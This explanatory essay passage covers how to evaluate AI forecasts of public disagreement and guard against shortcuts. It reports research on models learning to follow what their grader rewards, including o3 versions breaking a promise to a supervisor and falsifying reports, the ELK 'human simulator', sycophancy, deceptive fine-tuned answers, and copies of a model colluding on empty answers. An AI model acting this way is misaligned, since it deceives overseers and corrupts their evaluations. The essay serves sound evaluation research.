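If the evaluator scores only the levels of support, the forecaster with the poll does better, with an average error of 8 points against 10 for the forecaster who knows the reasons. But the forecaster with the poll misses the three shifts by an average of 11 points, while the other predicts all three exactly. The forecaster who knows the reasons misjudged how many people are in each camp but understood what would change their minds.

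With about 400 people per version, the evaluator would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of 10 points. If half the town goes to church, the evaluator would need about four times as many people to detect that churchgoers moved 10 points more than everyone else. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to leave out comparisons between groups, although a model that knows only typical effects is most likely to fail on them.

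A model could still predict many shifts from general rules, such as that people dislike higher prices, so the most useful changes are those for which the usual rule gives the wrong answer. If most opponents of Sunday opening worry about crowds, doubling the price might win some of them over. A forecaster who knew about that worry could predict this, but one relying only on the rule would expect opposition to grow.

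## How could a model score well without understanding, and can that be prevented?

An evaluator who can't afford to poll new versions of every question will still rely mostly on ordinary forecasts, and a model can use shortcuts to do well on those without knowing why people disagree. Some of these shortcuts are easy to block, but the hardest are those available to a model that can predict what its evaluator will reward.

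### Shortcuts and ways to block them

The simplest shortcut is to recall a published poll. To prevent this, the evaluator should write new questions, turn off the model's web search and record its forecasts before the polling starts. Each question works only once, because its results may end up in the training data of later models.

If only old polls are available, the evaluator can compare the model's errors on polls from before and after its training data ends. Suppose the model is off by an average of 4 points on the earlier polls and 9 on the later ones, while a simple baseline does equally well on both. Then much of the model's accuracy on the earlier polls probably comes from memory. Opinions may also have shifted since the training data ended, so the comparison is fairest on subjects where opinions change slowly.

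A model that remembers no relevant poll can still forecast the usual split for that type of question. Suppose about 60% of people typically support longer opening hours for public facilities, and a town votes on four such proposals:

| Proposal | Actual support | Always 50% | Always 60% | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library open on Saturdays | 80% | 50% | 60% | 62% |
| Museum open until nine | 65% | 50% | 60% | 56% |
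| Sports hall open until midnight | 55% | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| Park open all night | 40% | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Average error | | 15 points | 12.5 points | 9 points |

A forecaster who always says 60% beats the even split without considering the proposals. The evaluator can remove this credit by replacing the even split in SimBench's formula with the usual split. The cautious forecaster would then score 28 out of 100, and one who always says 60% would score zero. The evaluator should calculate the usual split from other polls, because no forecaster had these four results to average.

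Another shortcut is to hedge by forecasting close to 50%. Prelec and colleagues expected their respondents to do this, or to guess at random, when predicting other people's answers was too hard for them. Hedging works best when the evaluator picks questions that divide people. On the last two proposals alone, a constant forecast of 50% is off by only 7.5 points on average, compared with 12.5 for a constant forecast of 60%.

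The evaluator can detect empty hedging by also checking whether the forecasts rank the questions correctly by how much people disagree. The sports hall divided the town most, followed by the park, the museum and the library. The cautious forecaster gets this order right even though all her forecasts are too close to 50%, whereas someone who says 50% every time doesn't rank the proposals at all. The evaluator still needs the ordinary score, because the ranking would stay the same if she moved all her forecasts even closer to 50%.

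A model with web search may also find other people's forecasts. Metaculus and similar sites publish their users' combined forecasts, and betting market prices can be read as forecasts too. The evaluator can hide these from the model or use them as the baseline. To measure how much the model copies, the evaluator could tell one instance of it that the crowd's forecast is 40% and another that it is 70%. If the two instances then forecast 42% and 68%, they are mostly repeating what they were told. This may be sensible in everyday use, since other people's forecasts are good evidence, but it reveals little about what the model understands.

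Developers who train a model on the score itself are harder to guard against, because the score can keep improving after it has stopped measuring anything useful. This happened in one experiment in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), which aimed to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. The researchers asked true-or-false questions with and without a statement of the user's opinion and counted how often the model's answer changed. Under one of the rewards they tried, the model learned to give the same answer to every question. With the type of prompt used in training, the share of changed answers fell by 24 percentage points, an apparent improvement, but the model's accuracy when users stated an opinion fell by 25 points.

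The researchers could detect this failure because they also measured accuracy, which this reward ignored. Evaluators of forecasts also need a test that developers don't train on, such as predicting how answers would change if one premise changed. Developers shouldn't use that test to choose between versions of a model either, because trying fifty versions and releasing the one with the best result optimizes for the test even if no version trained on it.

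### When the model predicts its grader

The score for an explanation, unlike the result of a poll, often depends on what the evaluator wants to hear. If a person or another model judges the explanation, a tested model that can predict the judge's opinion can write whatever the judge will find convincing.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an extreme version of this problem. They imagine the SmartVault, a building where an AI system protects a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show, and another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer.

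Now suppose someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict this picture, the system has to take the tampering into account, so it has information that people watching the camera lack. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that the training might produce:

- The direct translator puts the system's own information into words, so it reports that the diamond is gone.
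- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, so it reports that the diamond is there.

In the training cases, people know what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people sometimes make mistakes in training, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

The human simulator would do extremely well on a test of predicting what evaluators believe. The danger is that it gives those predictions as its own answers. If an evaluator thinks a higher flame makes boiling water hotter, the human simulator will say so too. A good tutor also predicts that mistake, but in order to correct it.

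To tell the two apart, an evaluator can ask the model whether the water gets hotter and, separately, what a particular person would say. A model that gives different answers when that person is wrong can at least distinguish the truth from what people believe. But this test only works on questions whose answers the evaluator can check, and a model could answer those truthfully and still report what people believe on the rest. Christiano and colleagues are most concerned about questions whose answers people can't check.

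Another approach is to look inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals to recognize a human simulator by its similarity to a model that researchers know is predicting human behaviour. The reasoning is that both must contain a description of how people think and do many of the same calculations. This would be harder with a general language model, because any model that forecasts opinion well needs some description of how people think. Finding one wouldn't prove that the model uses it to choose its own answers.

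Training can make a model more inclined to do what it thinks its grader wants. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that a grader scores highly, so predicting the grader helps with almost any task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of these versions on invented articles, memos and other documents. For some copies, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and for others the documents said the reverse. None of the documents described how an AI had responded to these preferences, so the models had no example to imitate.

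In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
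| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An evaluator who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that training had made it more honest.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in a test that tempted models to falsify reports. They also planted beliefs about the grader's preferences on harmless points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leaders, or with a fictional European law. Training made little difference when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

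The researchers planted these beliefs through fine-tuning because stating a grader's preference in the prompt may let the model recognize that it is being tested. In one example, a model followed the users' preference because it predicted that graders would reward that choice. A model that predicts its grader well can therefore pass a simple test of whether it puts the grader first.

The evidence about how this tendency grows comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in unintended ways. However, Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in two other models, whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one question of style, the grader's supposed preference shifted gpt-oss-120b's choices by 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after. For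 Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

When a model forecasts disagreement, the best protection is to compare its forecasts, including any that follow from its explanations, with answers people give later. The evaluator can also vary who seems to be asking. If a model forecasts 45% support for a new tax when a business group commissions the forecast and 60% when a trade union does, its forecasts partly reflect what the client hopes to hear.

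### Paying for honest answers

When nobody knows the right answer, a payment rule can sometimes give people a reason to be honest. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) developed such a rule, called peer prediction, for ratings of products and sellers. Each person reports an opinion, such as whether a restaurant is good. The system uses that report to predict another person's report, then pays the first person according to how accurate the prediction was. If diners are more likely to like a restaurant that another diner liked, an honest report gives the system its best prediction. However, the system has to know in advance how people's opinions are related.

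Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also published in 2004, avoids this requirement by asking people to forecast one another's answers. A person who gives answer *k* receives

score = log(xₖ / ȳₖ) + Σ xⱼ log(yⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the actual share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is the share this person predicted, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part, the information score, is positive if the person's answer is more common than people predicted. The second part, the prediction score, is the same logarithmic score that Radas and Prelec used to find credible respondents.

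In the example about whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, two thirds of people say yes and forecast 86% yes, while one third say no and forecast 71% yes. Their scores, calculated before rounding, are:

| Answer | Actual share | Mean forecast | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 81% | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| No | 33% | 18% | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.61 |

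People who know that Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg earn more, even though nobody has looked up the answer. Like the surprisingly popular rule, this rule favors answers that are more common than people predicted, but it pays individuals instead of choosing an answer for the group.

A "yes" voter who knew these scores in advance would want to say no. But he doesn't know them, because he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Philadelphia is the capital, in which case 95% of people would say yes. If everyone else is honest, the voters can expect these information scores:

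| Voter | If they say yes | If they say no |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the answer is yes (2/3 sure) | 0.01 | −0.55 |
| Thinks the answer is no (5/6 sure) | −0.14 | 0.32 |

Both do best by saying what they believe, because people who hold an opinion expect the crowd to underestimate how common it is. This expectation comes from the rational kind of self-projection that Dawes described.

The prediction score penalizes lying about the forecast. Prelec and colleagues point out that someone who wants an answer to win under the surprisingly popular rule could deliberately predict few votes for it, and they recommend the truth serum to deter this. If a "yes" voter forecast 50% yes instead of 86%, his expected prediction score would fall from −0.07 to −0.35.

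Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by changing their own report as long as everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a large crowd whose members start with the same beliefs and reason by Bayes' rule. Honest answers can still be wrong, as those of the "yes" voters are. The truth serum also doesn't stop anyone from copying an old poll, as the clerk did.

### Copies that agree on an empty answer

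There are other equilibria besides honesty. If everyone says yes whatever they believe, and forecasts that 100% will say yes, they all score zero. Everyone could also say the opposite of what they believe and adjust their forecasts to match. For a yes-or-no question, this scores the same as honesty, because swapping the labels "yes" and "no" doesn't change the scores.

A thousand strangers would struggle to agree on a rule such as always saying yes, but copies of one model can follow one without communicating, because the same training can give them all the same habit. Doing so also doesn't lower their average score. When the two parts of the score are weighted equally, everyone's scores add up to zero, so the average is zero whether or not the copies answer honestly.

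Giving the prediction score half as much weight would not fully solve this. The honest voters in the Philadelphia example would then average 0.04, more than the zero that a group would get by always saying yes and predicting this correctly. But copies trying to maximize their total score could all say yes and forecast that only 1% would. Each would get an information score of 4.61 and lose half of that on the prediction score, leaving 2.30. This isn't an equilibrium, because any single copy could score higher by forecasting 100%, but copies that care only about the total have no reason to switch.

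Mixing a few copies into a large crowd of people would prevent most of this, because the copies couldn't control the shares or the average forecast. The evaluator could also include questions with known answers to detect a group that always says yes or always says the opposite of what it believes.

### Trying the payment rules on language models

In their main experiment, Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward for SmolLM3-3B, a small model with about 3 billion parameters. The crowd was 64 of the model's responses to the same question. Each response gave an answer and a forecast, and training made the higher-scoring responses more likely. The researchers didn't use the correct answers. They reasoned that a response that merely repeats the user's opinion contains no information about the model's own belief, so it should score lower on average than an honest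 one.

After training, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy when users stated opinions rose from 80% to 93%. A version rewarded for correct answers changed about 5% of its answers after training, so the truth serum worked about as well as an answer key on this measure.

The theory doesn't fully explain this success. Rewarding only the prediction score, which doesn't depend on whether a response's answer agrees with the user, reduced sycophancy almost as much. A variant called Robust BTS, which makes honesty an equilibrium even in small groups, had no significant effect. Peer Truth Serum, a simpler rule that collects no forecasts and gives larger rewards for agreement on rare answers, worked about as well as the full truth serum. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore suspect that the improvement came from the bonus for rarer answers and not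 from honesty being the strategy with the highest reward.

The results were also weaker for other models. On the same test, only one of four others improved significantly, and only with one of the two prompts. For that model, the researchers rejected the version picked by their usual rule, which gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion. They used the correct answers to choose another. They trained each version once and tested it on 100 questions. In longer conversations where users kept pushing back, all five models held their positions longer after training, but significantly so for only three.

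Another problem with this experiment is that the prompt asked what percentage of people would answer "true", but the researchers scored the forecast against the model's own 64 responses. Suppose the statement is that a higher flame makes boiling water hotter, and all 64 responses correctly answer "false" while 60% of people answer "true". A response that correctly forecasts 60% gets a prediction score of −0.92, while one that forecasts 1% gets a better score of −0.01. Training on this score could therefore make a model worse at predicting people's answers. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers were only a stand-in for the model's.

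Qiu and colleagues applied peer prediction to long written answers. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely model B's answer is before and after reading model A's. Model A then receives

score = log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

If reading A's answer doubles the probability the expert assigns to B's answer, A gains log 2, or about 0.69. If it halves that probability, A loses the same amount.

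To test this as a training method, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using a model with 135 million parameters as the expert, and this recovered most of the lost accuracy. Results were worse when the same small model, or one with 7 billion parameters, judged the answers directly.

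Peer prediction also identified deceptive answers best when the expert was much weaker than the models it was scoring. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone gains little from a witness, but for one who can't, honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of damage.

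The same reasoning implies that a strong expert is less useful. The correlation between scores and whether individual answers were correct was 0.19 for an expert with 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. When the larger model judged answers directly, the correlation was 0.24. In another test, one copy of a model tried to be honest and another tried to deceive. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models.

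The method also worked better in some subjects than others. Averaged over whole topics, scores and accuracy correlated at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' starting beliefs may differ less in science, which would suit the theory. If so, peer prediction is least reliable where people and models differ most in how they look at a question, which is where a forecast of disagreement would be most interesting.

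Copies that deceive in the same way can also support one another. In a group of four copies of Llama, with a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The researchers' proof covers a single participant who departs from honesty, not a group that does so together. Models could also support one another's wrong answers without intending to deceive, since they often make the same mistakes.

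### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Some forecasts of disagreement can't be checked against a poll, such as those about unpolled versions of the plan to open the town pool on Sundays. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that are impossible or very slow to resolve. Forecasters are split into groups, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to another group's median forecast. If the other group is trying to be accurate, and a forecaster has no reason to expect it to be wrong in a particular direction, the forecaster's best guess at its median is their own honest forecast.

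Reciprocal scoring fails when a forecaster knows something that the other group doesn't. Suppose the pollster has talked to the town's swimming club and expects 40% to support a certain version of the plan, but thinks the other group will say 60%. He will earn the most by forecasting 60%. In effect, the method rewards him for acting as a human simulator, reporting what he expects others to believe instead of his own belief. The truth serum avoids part of this conflict by collecting a person's own answer separately from the forecast of everyone else's.

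If both groups consist of copies of one model, they can match each other's forecasts by assuming the other copies will answer as they do, even if the forecasts are nonsense. The evaluator should therefore compare the model with skilled human forecasters or with models that make different mistakes. The evaluator could also choose a few versions of the plan at random after everyone has submitted their forecasts, poll the town on them, and pay forecasters according to the results. Because the forecasters couldn't tell in advance which versions the evaluator would check, they would have a reason to be accurate about all of them.
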